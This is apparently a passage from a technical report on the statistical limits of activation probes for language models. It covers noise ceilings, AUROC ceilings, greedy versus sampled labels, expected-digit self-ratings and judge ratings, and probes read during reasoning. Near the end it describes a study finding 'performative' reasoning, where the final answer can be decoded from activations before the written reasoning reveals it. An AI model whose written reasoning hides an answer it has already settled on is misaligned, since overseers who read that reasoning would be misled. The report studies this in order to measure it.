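### Can noise explain the fall from 0.58 to 0.40?

If the probe tracked propensity equally well at low and high effort, the two correlations would differ only because their noise ceilings differ. The ratio of the ceilings would be 0.40/0.58 = 0.69. Reliability is the square of the ceiling, so it would have to drop to about 48% of its former value.

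With 5 rollouts, reliability is 5/(5+s), where s is the noise ratio. If s is 1 at low effort, reliability there is 0.83, and reliability at high effort would have to be 0.40, which requires s = 7.6. Even if the low-effort labels had no noise, s would have to reach 5.5 at high effort. The propensities would therefore have to be closer together at high effort than at low effort.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether problems differ in how often the model solves them. A model that is right on 84% of attempts might solve every problem 84% of the time (reliability 0), or it might always solve 84% of the problems and never solve the rest (reliability 1).

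The number of correct answers on each problem, from 0 to 5, would settle the matter. At high effort, the majority vote over five answers was right on 84% of the competition problems, but two very different distributions of propensity fit that figure. The table below was calculated for this report, assuming that propensities follow a Beta distribution and that a vote is right when at least three of the five answers are.

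| High-effort spread | 0 right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 right | Average success | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarized (s = 1) | 5% | 5% | 6% | 8% | 12% | 64% | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Bunched (s = 7.6) | 1% | 4% | 11% | 22% | 31% | 31% | 0.74 | 0.40 |

Under the polarized spread, the noise is the same at both settings. Spearman's correction then raises the correlations to 0.64 at low effort and 0.44 at high effort, so the probe does track success less well at high effort. Under the bunched spread, the corrected correlation is 0.64 at both settings, so the apparent decline is entirely attenuation. The labels are success rates over five rollouts, so they can be used to tell the two spreads apart without new sampling. The average success rate alone would also help, because it is 2 points below the majority-vote accuracy under the polarized spread and 10 points below it under the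 bunched spread.

The bunched spread seems unlikely for problems that range from middle-school contests to the Harvard–MIT tournament. It would mean that the model almost never fails all five attempts at a problem. An intermediate spread could still explain part of the decline.

Tied scores also limit rank correlations. If 64% of problems have a perfect score and the probe gives each one a different output, the ties alone keep the rank correlation below about 0.86, even if the probe puts every untied pair in the right order. At low effort, with s = 1 and about a third of problems at five out of five, the limit is 0.97. Easier problems can therefore lower a rank correlation without any change in s. Reporting an ordinary correlation as well would avoid this problem, and the square-root formula for the ceiling applies to it exactly.

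If each predictor tracks propensity equally well at low and high effort, noise in the test labels multiplies every predictor's correlation by the same factor. In the first table, the factor from low to high effort was 0.69 for activations, 0.60 for question words and 0.63 for question length. With 2,975 test problems, the differences between these factors could be due to chance. The similar drops are consistent with a common cause such as label noise or ties, but also with the model's remaining failures being harder to predict from any source. The correlation for a small neural network that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on the same activations fell much further, from 0.44 to 0.11. Noise in the test labels cannot explain that extra drop, which is probably due to overfitting to a small, noisy training set.

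### Human difficulty as a less noisy label

The gap between human difficulty and the model's own success is a harder test for attenuation. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Chris Russell, 2025), an earlier study, showed that activations encode difficulty, mostly using the human scores. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) calculated these scores from the percentage of students who solved each problem. A percentage based on many students has very little sampling noise. If 40% of 10,000 students solve a problem, the standard error is about half a percentage point.

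Percentages from different contests are not directly comparable, because stronger students enter the harder ones. Ding and colleagues therefore used item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of problems and the ability of students on one scale. In the version they describe, a student of ability θ solves problem i with probability

$$c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-(\theta-b_i)}},$$

where b is the problem's difficulty and c the chance of guessing the answer. They rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. The results have a standard deviation of 0.244 across problems, and four published examples have uncertainties between 0.018 and 0.085. If those four are typical and the uncertainties are standard deviations, the reliability is about 0.94 and the ceiling 0.97.

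The Qwen labels are also fairly reliable, because each averages 50 rollouts. Qwen 7B's correlations are 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.64 for its own success. Noise could explain this gap only if the 50-rollout success rates had a reliability of at most (0.64/0.87)² = 0.54, which requires s to be at least 42. With an average success rate of one half, the propensities would then have a standard deviation of only 0.08. That is hard to believe for problems of such varied difficulty, so attenuation does not plausibly explain the gap.

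Sampling noise could explain more of the gap for GPT-OSS-20B, whose labels use 5 rollouts. Matching the human correlation of 0.84 would require s = 5.5 at low effort and s = 16.5 at high effort. The high-effort value is more than twice that of the bunched spread above, so even that spread would leave much of the high-effort gap unexplained.

Averaging over many students also changes what the label measures, because it mostly removes individual differences, such as one student finding geometry easier than number theory. A single model's success rate still reflects that model's particular strengths and weaknesses, however many rollouts are used. The average success rate of many different models would be a closer equivalent of the human label. Without that comparison, it remains possible that the correlation is higher for human difficulty partly because group averages are easier to predict than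 individual results.

### Greedy answers as labels

Some studies avoid sampling noise by using *greedy decoding*, or a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token and so almost always gives the same answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) labeled each question by whether the model's one greedy answer was correct. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, geography, birth years, Olympic medals, arithmetic and school mathematics. Their probe uses a difference between average activations, like the one in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, but reads the activations at the question's last token.

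The paper notes in a footnote that labels from sampled answers are partly random, so no classifier could predict them perfectly, and that this problem does not arise at temperature zero. It also lists the use of a single answer as a limitation, because this "ignores stochasticity of answer generation", and suggests drawing several samples. The two statements are compatible because they concern different quantities. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so the ceiling for predicting the greedy label is 1, but that label records whether one particular answer is right and gives much less information about how often the model would be right in normal use.

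If the greedy answer is correct exactly when the propensity is above 0.5, a question the model gets right on 55% of rollouts has the same label as one it gets right on 99%, while questions at 49% and 51% have opposite labels. If propensities were also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the greedy labels, and therefore a probe that predicted them perfectly, would correlate 0.87 with propensity.

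The real relationship between greedy labels and propensity is probably looser, especially for long answers. The most probable first token can lead into a line of reasoning that usually fails, even if most sampled answers begin differently and succeed. Repeating the greedy answer won't reveal this, because the repeats agree perfectly and give an estimated reliability of 1. To measure the relationship, a researcher would have to sample several answers to some of the questions and correlate the greedy labels with the fraction of sampled answers that are correct.

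Greedy labels are the right target for a product that uses greedy decoding. If the model normally samples, greedy labels replace random error with a fixed error that averaging over more greedy runs cannot remove.

### The ceiling for AUROC

Both studies score yes/no predictions with the AUC across questions, reported as AUROC. For sampled answers, the ceiling is how often a perfect probe, whose output equals the propensity, ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

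Take propensities spread uniformly from 0 to 1, with one rollout per prompt. Prompts with high propensity are overrepresented among the successes, whose propensities have density 2p. The failures have density 2(1−p), so the chance that a random failure has a propensity below p is 2p − p². Averaging this over the successes gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max} = \int_0^1 2p\,(2p-p^2)\,dp = \frac{4}{3}-\frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6}.$$

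The same argument works for any spread. If m is the average propensity, and p and p′ are the propensities of two randomly chosen prompts, the ceiling is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{E}|p-p'|}{4m(1-m)}.$$

This formula and the following values were derived for this report.

| Spread of propensities | Correlation ceiling, 1 rollout | AUROC ceiling, 1 rollout |
|---|---|---|
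| Beta(0.5, 0.5): mostly near 0 or 1 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Beta(1, 1): uniform | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Beta(2.5, 2.5): moderately bunched | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Beta(0.1, 4.9): rare behavior | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Beta(5, 5): bunched around 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Two spreads of propensities with the same correlation ceiling can have very different AUROC ceilings. For the rare behavior, most prompts have almost no chance of showing it, so a perfect probe ranks the few that do show it above nearly all the others. An AUROC of 0.80 would be impressive for uniform propensities, higher than even a perfect probe could be expected to reach for the moderately bunched ones, and mediocre for the rare behavior.

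Medical risk scores have the same limit. Van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, simulated 100,000 people whose events occurred with exactly the probability that the score predicted. This perfect score had an AUROC of 0.83 when the risks were uniformly distributed, 0.93 when most were near 0 or 1, and 0.67 when they followed a bell curve. By common rules of thumb, an AUROC of 0.67 is poor or moderate. *How accurate can genetic predictions be?* looks for the distribution of risks that maximizes AUROC for a given average risk and share of variance explained. For rollouts, this means that the AUROC ceiling can vary even when average accuracy and reliability are fixed.

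A majority vote is a less noisy label than a single answer. If the vote over five answers is right whenever at least three of them are, the ceiling for uniform propensities rises from 5/6 to 13/14, or about 0.93. Voting also changes the target, as greedy decoding does. For example, a propensity of 0.8 becomes a 94% chance that the vote is right.

Of the 36 AUROCs that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report for probes trained on trivia questions, ten exceed 5/6. The highest is 0.88, for naming the country a city is in. Their labels come from greedy answers, so the ceiling is 1 and these results need no special explanation. With sampled labels, an AUROC reliably above 5/6 would mean either that the propensities were more concentrated near 0 and 1 than a uniform distribution, or that information about the answer had leaked into the probe.

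For GPT-OSS-20B on the competition problems, success under a fixed decoding rule is about as predictable as the success rate when both are measured on a scale where chance is 0 and perfection is 1. Lugoloobi and colleagues say that success under a fixed rule is more predictable, because AUROCs above 0.7 look stronger than rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. But chance is 0.5 for an AUROC and 0 for a rank correlation, so the AUROC must be doubled and reduced by 1 before the two are compared. From low to high effort, the model's AUROCs for majority votes were 0.79, 0.74 and 0.69, which become 0.59, 0.47 and 0.38. The rank correlations for the success rate were 0.58, 0.50 and 0.40.

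For some of the other AUROCs, small test sets are a bigger concern than the ceiling. GPT-OSS-20B's AUROC for majority votes, averaged over three benchmarks, fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. It did not fall on MATH, the largest benchmark with 5,000 test problems, where it was 0.85 at low effort and 0.86 at high effort. About four fifths of the drop in the average comes from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. The model failed only two of them at high effort, so the AUROC is based on just 56 pairs of one solved and one failed problem. The probe ordered 21 of these pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.375 with a standard error of roughly 0.2.

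AIME 2025 also accounts for most of the apparent advantage of greedy labels over majority-vote labels. For Qwen 1.5B, the average AUROC was 0.84 for greedy answers and 0.76 for majority votes, and Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding makes the target less noisy. On MATH the two values were nearly identical (0.837 and 0.838). On AIME 2025 they were 0.911 and 0.712, but only two of the 30 greedy answers were right. The noise argument is sound in theory, but these results provide little evidence for or against it.

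### What the question's words already predict

A probe can approach the ceiling using only information that is already in the question's wording. For example, difficult problems may contain words such as "polynomial" or "tetrahedron", which a program could count without access to the activations. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with a linear model on TF-IDF features, which represent a question by its word counts and give more weight to words that occur in few questions.

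The words of a problem alone predict human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.74, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for activations. For the models' own success, the correlations are 0.25 to 0.47 for words and 0.40 to 0.64 for activations. Squaring the rank correlations gives a rough equivalent of R². By that measure, activations from GPT-OSS-20B at low effort improve on words by 0.16 for both human difficulty and the model's own success. Much of the higher correlation for human difficulty therefore comes from information in the wording of the problem.

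A stronger text model can raise this baseline considerably. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained two classifiers on question embeddings, lists of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. On new trivia questions, the better classifier outperformed the activation probe for all six language models, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90 against 0.73 to 0.83. The comparison somewhat favors the embeddings, because that classifier used many decision trees while the probe used a single direction.

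The order mostly reversed when the researchers tested the same predictors on other subjects. For the birth years of notable people, the activation probe scored 0.68 to 0.83 and the tree classifier 0.52 to 0.62. A text classifier can learn which trivia topics a model knows well, but that helps little with birth years. Activations seem to contain a more general signal of whether the model knows an answer, though this signal did not extend to school mathematics, where the probe trained on trivia scored between 0.50 and 0.60.

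### Scoring a probe between floor and ceiling

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines the baseline and the ceiling in one measure. The *floor* is the highest R² that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, and the ceiling is the highest R² that the full input allows. The difference between them is the *headroom*, and the probe's result becomes the share of it that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

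Garg tested the measure on small transformers, in a task where the exact floor and ceiling are known. Each simulated example gives an estimate and a sampling variance from each of several studies of one effect, and the network has to predict the true effect. To weight the studies correctly, it must also infer how much the effect itself varies from study to study, which shows only in the scatter of the estimates. The probe's target is the logarithm of the studies' total weight. The floor uses only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also uses the estimates.

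The networks trained on data in which most of the variation was real. Garg then tested them on data dominated by sampling variance, with these results for the largest network:

| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

The raw score fell by more than a third, but the ceiling fell even further because the shifted data contain less information about the hidden variation. The probe recovered about the same share of what remained, so the lower score doesn't show that the network's internal representation deteriorated. When Garg probed for the hidden variation itself, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.34 while the recovered share went from 84% to 85%. The predictions did get worse, with errors 12 to 15 times as large in all but the smallest network. A stable share shows that the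 information is still in the activations, but not that the network uses it well.

The noise ceiling is a special case of Garg's ceiling. If the target is the success rate over K rollouts and the full input is the prompt, the best possible prediction is the propensity, and its R² equals the reliability. Garg reanalyzed published probes of language models, mostly of fixed facts such as the coordinates of a place, and set the ceiling to 1 when the true value was unknown, as it usually was. For sampled answers, a ceiling of 1 can badly understate how much a probe recovers. With uniform propensities and one rollout, the true ceiling is 0.33, so a probe with an R² of 0.25 and a floor of 0.10 recovers 64% of the gap between floor and ceiling. If the ceiling is set to 1, the same probe recovers only 17%.

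By this measure, the result for GPT-OSS-20B depends heavily on the missing counts. With squared rank correlations as approximate R² values and question words as the floor, the probe recovers about 24% of the headroom at low effort if s is 1. At high effort it recovers about 13% under the polarized spread and 29% under the bunched one. So from low to high effort, the probe loses about half its advantage over the question's wording if the spread is polarized, and none if it is bunched. These shares also depend on the simple inputs used for the floor, and a better text model, like the one that beat the activation probe on trivia, would probably lower them.

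## Numeric self-ratings read from the output distribution

When a model gives a rating from 0 to 9 as a single token, its average rating over infinitely many rollouts can be calculated without sampling, from the probabilities it assigns to the ten digits. Its success rate on a competition problem has to be estimated from repeated rollouts, because each solution takes hundreds of tokens.

*Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) used such ratings to test whether a model's reports about itself agree with its activations. For a larger, revised version of the study, Martorell and Bianchi generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with another model playing the user. At every turn they asked the tested model to rate, for example, "how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9". They kept the questions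 and ratings out of the conversation, so one rating could not influence the next.

The questions covered wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, each with its own probe. For wellbeing, the researchers had the model answer neutral questions under instructions to be happy and under instructions to be sad. The probe's direction is the difference between the two average activations, with each coordinate divided by its variance. "Wellbeing" is therefore a label for this direction, and the results don't depend on whether the model feels anything.

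### The expected digit

The *expected digit* is the average of the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities:

$$r = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,p(i).$$

Here p(i) is the probability that the answer is digit i, rescaled so that the ten probabilities sum to 1. The rescaling changed little, because the digits already had 99.9% of the probability on average.

In one conversation about moving to a new city, Llama 3.1 8B answered 5 to the wellbeing question, and its expected digit was 5.29. As a hypothetical example, if the probabilities were 0.10 for a 4, 0.60 for a 5, 0.21 for a 6 and 0.09 for a 7, the expected digit would be 0.40 + 3.00 + 1.26 + 0.63 = 5.29. A single digit sampled from this distribution would have a standard deviation of 0.77, and the average of 100 would have a standard error of 0.08. The expected digit has no sampling noise. For a one-token answer it is the propensity itself, so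 its noise ceiling is 1.

The probabilities also give the reliability of a sampled digit without repeated rollouts, because the noise variance at each turn is the sum of (i − r)²p(i) over the ten digits.

Martorell and Bianchi compared the expected digit with the *greedy digit* (the most probable one) and a digit sampled in the ordinary way. Across 32,000 answers, they calculated each version's rank correlation with the matching probe. The probe used the activations at the token where the answer begins, before the model had chosen a digit. The last column below was calculated for this report.

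| State | Expected digit | Greedy digit | Sampled digit | Implied reliability of one sampled digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Interest | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Focus | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.34 (very uncertain) |
| Impulsivity | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.64 (very uncertain) |

By the square-root rule, the squared ratio of the sampled to the expected correlation estimates the reliability. This is (0.31/0.44)² = 0.50 for wellbeing and (0.23/0.39)² = 0.35 for interest, which correspond to noise ratios of about 1 and 1.9. A researcher without access to the probabilities would need roughly 9 sampled answers per turn for wellbeing, and 17 for interest, to reach a reliability of 0.9. The correlations for focus and impulsivity are too small for this calculation, because rounding them to two decimals would alone allow estimates from 0.27 to 0.43 for focus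 and from 0.51 to 0.80 for impulsivity.

Even the first two estimates are approximate, because ties between sampled digits also lower these rank correlations. The reliability may therefore be somewhat higher than the ratio implies.

The two versions also use different temperatures. The expected digits use 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while the sampled digits use 0.8, which shifts probability towards the most likely answers. In the invented example, a temperature of 0.8 would lower the expected digit from 5.29 to 5.24 and the standard deviation of a sampled digit from 0.77 to 0.67.

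Finally, the correlations are averages over eight models. If reliability differs between models, the ratio mostly reflects those with the strongest correlations.

### What the greedy digit loses

The greedy digit is perfectly repeatable, yet it correlates less well with the probe than the expected digit does. It keeps only the most probable digit, much as greedy labels for correctness reduce a success rate to right or wrong. Suppose that at a second turn the probabilities are 0.30 for a 4, 0.60 for a 5 and 0.10 for a 6, so the expected digit is 4.80. At a third turn the probabilities for the same digits are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, so the expected digit is 5.45. The greedy digit is 5 at the first two turns and 6 at the third. Using greedy digits therefore removes the 0.49 difference between the first two expected digits and increases the 0.16 difference between the first and third to a whole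 point.

In the first version of the study, Llama 3.2 3B's greedy answers used between 1.1 and 3.9 different digits on average, depending on the state. At eight of the ten turns, its impulsivity rating was the same in all 40 conversations, so it couldn't correlate with anything at those turns.

Sampled digits are noisier, but averaging them reduces the noise. With the reliabilities estimated above, the average of two sampled digits would correlate with the probe about as well as the greedy digit for both wellbeing and interest, and the average of three would correlate more strongly.

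A wider spread of answers doesn't necessarily mean more information. Martorell and Bianchi measured spread by entropy, which is higher when answers are distributed more evenly over more values. For wellbeing, the entropy was 1.35 bits for sampled digits and 1.43 bits for expected digits. But part of the spread in the sampled digits is noise, and they correlated much less with the probe than the expected digits did.

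### Expected ratings from judge models

Researchers often use a language model, called a *judge model*, to rate other models' answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the expected rating with the most probable one on pairs of answers for which the preferred answer was known. The expected rating identified the preferred answer more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges rated each answer separately from 1 to 9 without first explaining their ratings, using the expected rating raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

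Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. Llama's most probable ratings were equal for 35% of pairs, and each tie counted as half right. The expected rating chose correctly on 69% of those pairs, which adds 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 of the 7.1 percentage points gained. By the same calculation, ties account for 3.7 of GPT-4o's 4.0 points. A finer scale did not reduce ties, since GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied slightly more often with 99 possible grades than with nine.

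Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models rate each response ten times at temperature 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%. For three of the judges, expected ratings ranked 22 models' answers to the same prompt closer to a reference ranking than written ratings did. The rank correlation rose from 0.38 with written ratings to 0.42 with expected ratings for Phi-4, from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene-1.

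On seven sets of varied responses with human or GPT-4 ratings, the same three judges did almost no better with expected ratings than with written ones. Their average correlations were 0.59, 0.61 and 0.63 using written ratings and 0.59, 0.60 and 0.64 using expected ratings. A likely reason is that responses to many different prompts vary widely in quality, so the judge's sampling noise is small by comparison. The same noise matters more when the responses are close in quality.

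Qwen3 14B was an exception, with its rank correlation falling from 0.40 with written ratings to −0.15 with expected ones. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities, but the 1-to-10 scale may also have contributed. If a model has no single token for "10", that rating begins with the token "1", and a calculation based on the first token would count it as a 1. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2025) rescaled ratings from 0–10 to 1–9 because most of the models tested had no token for "10".

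### Asking the question changes the state

For wellbeing, the expected digit still correlates only 0.44 with the probe, and sampling noise can't explain why the correlation isn't higher. Martorell and Bianchi found that the timing of the probe matters much more. The table gives averages over the eight models. Each association is the change in rating, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation rise in probe score, adjusted for conversation turn.

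| State | Association before the question | Association after the question | Shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | −2.8 SD |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −5.3 SD |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | −1.1 SD |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | +3.0 SD |

"Before" is the average probe score over the model's previous response, and "after" is the score at the token where its answer to the rating question begins. The last column compares that token with the start of the model's next response when the conversation continues without the rating question. Across the 32 combinations of model and state, the median shift was about 3.1 standard deviations. Asking the model to rate the length of its last response caused similar shifts, so the effect is not specific to questions about feelings.

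The rating question changed which conversations scored high and which scored low, as well as shifting scores overall. A uniform shift alone would not have changed the correlations. In conversations that continued normally, wellbeing scores at the start of one response correlated 0.58 with scores at the start of the next. Scores after the rating question correlated only 0.17 with scores at the start of the next normal response. For focus, the two correlations were 0.57 and 0.00.

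Spearman's correction can't strengthen the weak association before the question, because neither the expected digit nor the probe score has sampling noise. A completely insensitive probe is also unlikely to explain the weak association, because the wellbeing scores differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations when the researchers told the models to respond as happily or as unhappily as possible. But natural differences between conversations are smaller, and the probe may track them less well.

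In the first version of the study, the expected digit had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with probe scores from before the question, based on 40 conversations with Llama 3.2 3B. For the same model, the revised version reports associations of 0.01 to 0.06, none statistically significant. The revision used new conversations, rebuilt the probes and changed the statistics, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. Sampling noise does not explain the difference, because both versions use the expected digit.

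A *steering* experiment, which added the probe's direction to the activations, supports the revised conclusion. Steering Llama 3.2 3B only before the question barely changed its ratings for three of the four states, although it moved the probe scores for the previous response by 9 to 16 standard deviations. Steering from the question onwards had 68–104% of the effect of steering throughout.

Even the association after the question may partly reflect the answer the model is about to give, because the probe takes its reading at the same token where the model computes the digit's probabilities.

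### Where the method stops

Long reasoning before the answer limits what the final probabilities can show. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard decomposition, in which x is the prompt, z a chain of reasoning and y the answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z).$$

After one chain of reasoning, the model's output probabilities give only p(y|x,z) for that chain. The noise in a sampled rating has two parts:

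$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathrm{E}_z[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x,z)] + \mathrm{Var}_z(\mathrm{E}[y \mid x,z]).$$

The expected digit removes the randomness of the final token but not the variation between chains. Suppose that half of a model's chains lead to a rating of 4 and the other half to an 8, each with near certainty. After any one chain, the expected digit looks precise but is two points away from the true average of 6, an error that only repeated rollouts would reveal.

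Models that reason become nearly certain of their final token. Licht had three models rate the emotional intensity of short videos. With reasoning switched on, almost all the probability for nearly every video fell on one digit. With reasoning off or at its minimum, the probabilities were more spread out. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in judge models that wrote a brief explanation first. On RewardBench, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution fell from 0.103 without an explanation to 0.039 with one. Wang and colleagues generated only one greedy explanation per judgment, so they could not measure how much the ratings would vary between explanations.

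Free text scored by a judge has the same limitation. Using the judge's expected rating removes the noise from sampling a grade, but the noise from sampling the text remains. Measuring the propensity of the model under study therefore still requires several texts, and any consistent error by the judge will remain.

Some companies also hide the probabilities. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series saying that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user could get the probabilities with reasoning switched off, but not when the answer had to follow a set format. This rarely affects the model being probed, because a researcher with access to its activations can also calculate its output probabilities. It matters more when a closed model is the judge, because the researcher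 then has to sample the rating several times and average the results.

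## Probes read while the answer is being written

The noise ceiling for a single rollout applies to a probe that reads activations before the answer begins. Once the model has started to write, the text already reflects some of the random draws, and so do the activations. A probe can then predict the run's outcome better than any probe that reads only the prompt, so the ceiling depends on where in the text the probe reads.

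### How the ceiling rises

A *prefix* is the prompt plus the part of the answer written so far. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) defines a prefix's *continuation value* as the probability that a continuation sampled from that prefix ends in a correct answer. Before the first token, this value is V₀, the prompt's propensity. Once the final answer is in the text, the value equals the run's score, y, which is 1 or 0.

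The law of total variance applies at every position t:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(V_t) + \mathrm{E}[V_t(1-V_t)], \qquad \text{ceiling}_t = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}}.$$

The next token turns one prefix into several possible longer ones, whose values average to the value of the shorter one. This gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(V_{t+1}) = \mathrm{Var}(V_t) + \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(V_{t+1} \mid \text{prefix}_t)].$$

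The last term cannot be negative, so the ceiling never falls as the answer is written. It starts at the ordinary noise ceiling and reaches 1 by the last token. We derived this ceiling for this report.

Suppose a model starts every solution with one of two methods. Method A leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and method B 20% of the time. The model uses A in 80% of rollouts on half of the problems and in 20% on the other half. Its propensity to answer correctly is then 0.76 on the first half and 0.34 on the second.

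| Where the probe reads | Possible continuation values | Correlation ceiling | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.76 or 0.34 | 0.42 | 71% |
| After the choice of method | 0.90 or 0.20 | 0.70 | 85% |
| After the final answer | 1 or 0 | 1.00 | 100% |

A probe that correlates 0.30 with success before the answer and 0.50 after the choice of method reaches 71% of the ceiling both times, so the whole increase comes from the higher ceiling. If the correlation had stayed at 0.30, the probe would have dropped from 71% to 43% of the ceiling.

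### Why accuracy changes along a chain of reasoning

A rising curve can also mean that an outcome that was never in doubt has become easier to decode. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect almost in isolation, because its models ran at temperature zero, where the ceiling is 1 from the start.

They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B reason through problems from three mathematics datasets. For each model and dataset, they trained a small neural network on activations from 10,000 solutions and tested it on 1,000 others, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in both sets. They read the activations at the end of the prompt and then after every tenth of the solution. As a baseline, they trained BERT, an older language model, on the text alone.

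| Model and dataset | Text baseline, before the answer | Probe, before the answer | Halfway | At 90% | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA algebra | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama, olympiad problems | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Llama, Chinese school problems | 66.2% | 69.1% | 67.2% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, AQuA algebra | 60.1% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 67.4% | 80.2% |
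| Mistral, olympiad problems | 68.8% | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, Chinese school problems | 65.5% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 71.4% |

Before the first token, the probes were right 60% to 76.4% of the time. Accuracy changed little in most rows as the answer was written. With 1,000 test problems, the standard error of each figure is about 1.4 percentage points, so several of the changes could be due to chance. The later readings used the layer that had been most accurate before the answer began, which may have slightly favored the first reading.

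Both large gains are on AQuA. For Mistral, most of the gain comes in the last tenth of the solution. Afzal and colleagues noticed that Mistral's wrong solutions often end by suggesting that the question or the answer options are faulty, and the probe could have picked up such remarks. None of these gains can come from resolving sampling noise, because there was none.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied sampled answers, where both effects can operate. They tried to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS-120B would eventually choose, using activations from part of its reasoning. Their attention probes combine the activations of all tokens so far and learn which tokens to weight most heavily. They trained the probes on randomly cut prefixes of answers to MMLU, a broad test of mostly factual knowledge. They tested the probes on 528 other MMLU questions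 and on 157 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems.

According to Goodfire's web summary of *Reasoning Theater*, the best probe was right 88% of the time on MMLU, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. Probes that read a single token reached at most 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. On GPQA-Diamond, the attention probes started near chance and improved gradually, as did *forced answering*, in which the researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model choose at once.

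For this kind of label, the ceiling on accuracy is the probability of the model's most likely final answer given the prefix, averaged over runs. It can't be lower than the model's own accuracy, because a predictor that always picked the correct option would match the model's answer that often. Both models answer well over half of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, so the ceiling before reasoning was well over 50%, while the probes were near 25%. Most of the initial gap therefore can't be due to sampling noise. The models probably hadn't worked out the answer yet, as the weak forced answers also suggest.

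On MMLU, the high early accuracy implies that the ceiling was already high and that the question largely determined the answer. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning that follows "performative" when the probe can decode the answer but the text does not yet reveal it. Sampling several complete rollouts per question would measure the initial ceiling directly, though the researchers note that resampling takes a great deal of compute for models of this size.

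### Separating the run from the question

Comparing a successful and a failed run on the same question isolates the part of the outcome that the prompt did not determine. In the two-method example, the within-question AUROC of a perfect probe rises from 0.5 before the answer to 0.78 once the model has chosen a method. A within-question AUROC above 0.5 on new questions is direct evidence that the activations contain some information about the random choices already made during sampling.

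In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model's answers to synthetic logic questions would be correct. The model, Ouro-RLTT, passes each token through the same layers four times. Kirin averaged its activations over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each answer, leaving out answers that had already stated a conclusion. The probe's AUROC was 0.76 across questions. In 73 pairs of answers to the same question, it scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time, and it did the same on a second set of questions. A language model trained on the visible text did about as well when comparing answers to the same question in the second set, which makes sense because random draws enter the activations through the tokens.

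Answers that have stated a conclusion need to be left out, because their ceiling is close to 1 and the probe may only be recognizing a result already written in the text. In an earlier test, Kirin cut each answer just before its "final answer" line, but an audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then.

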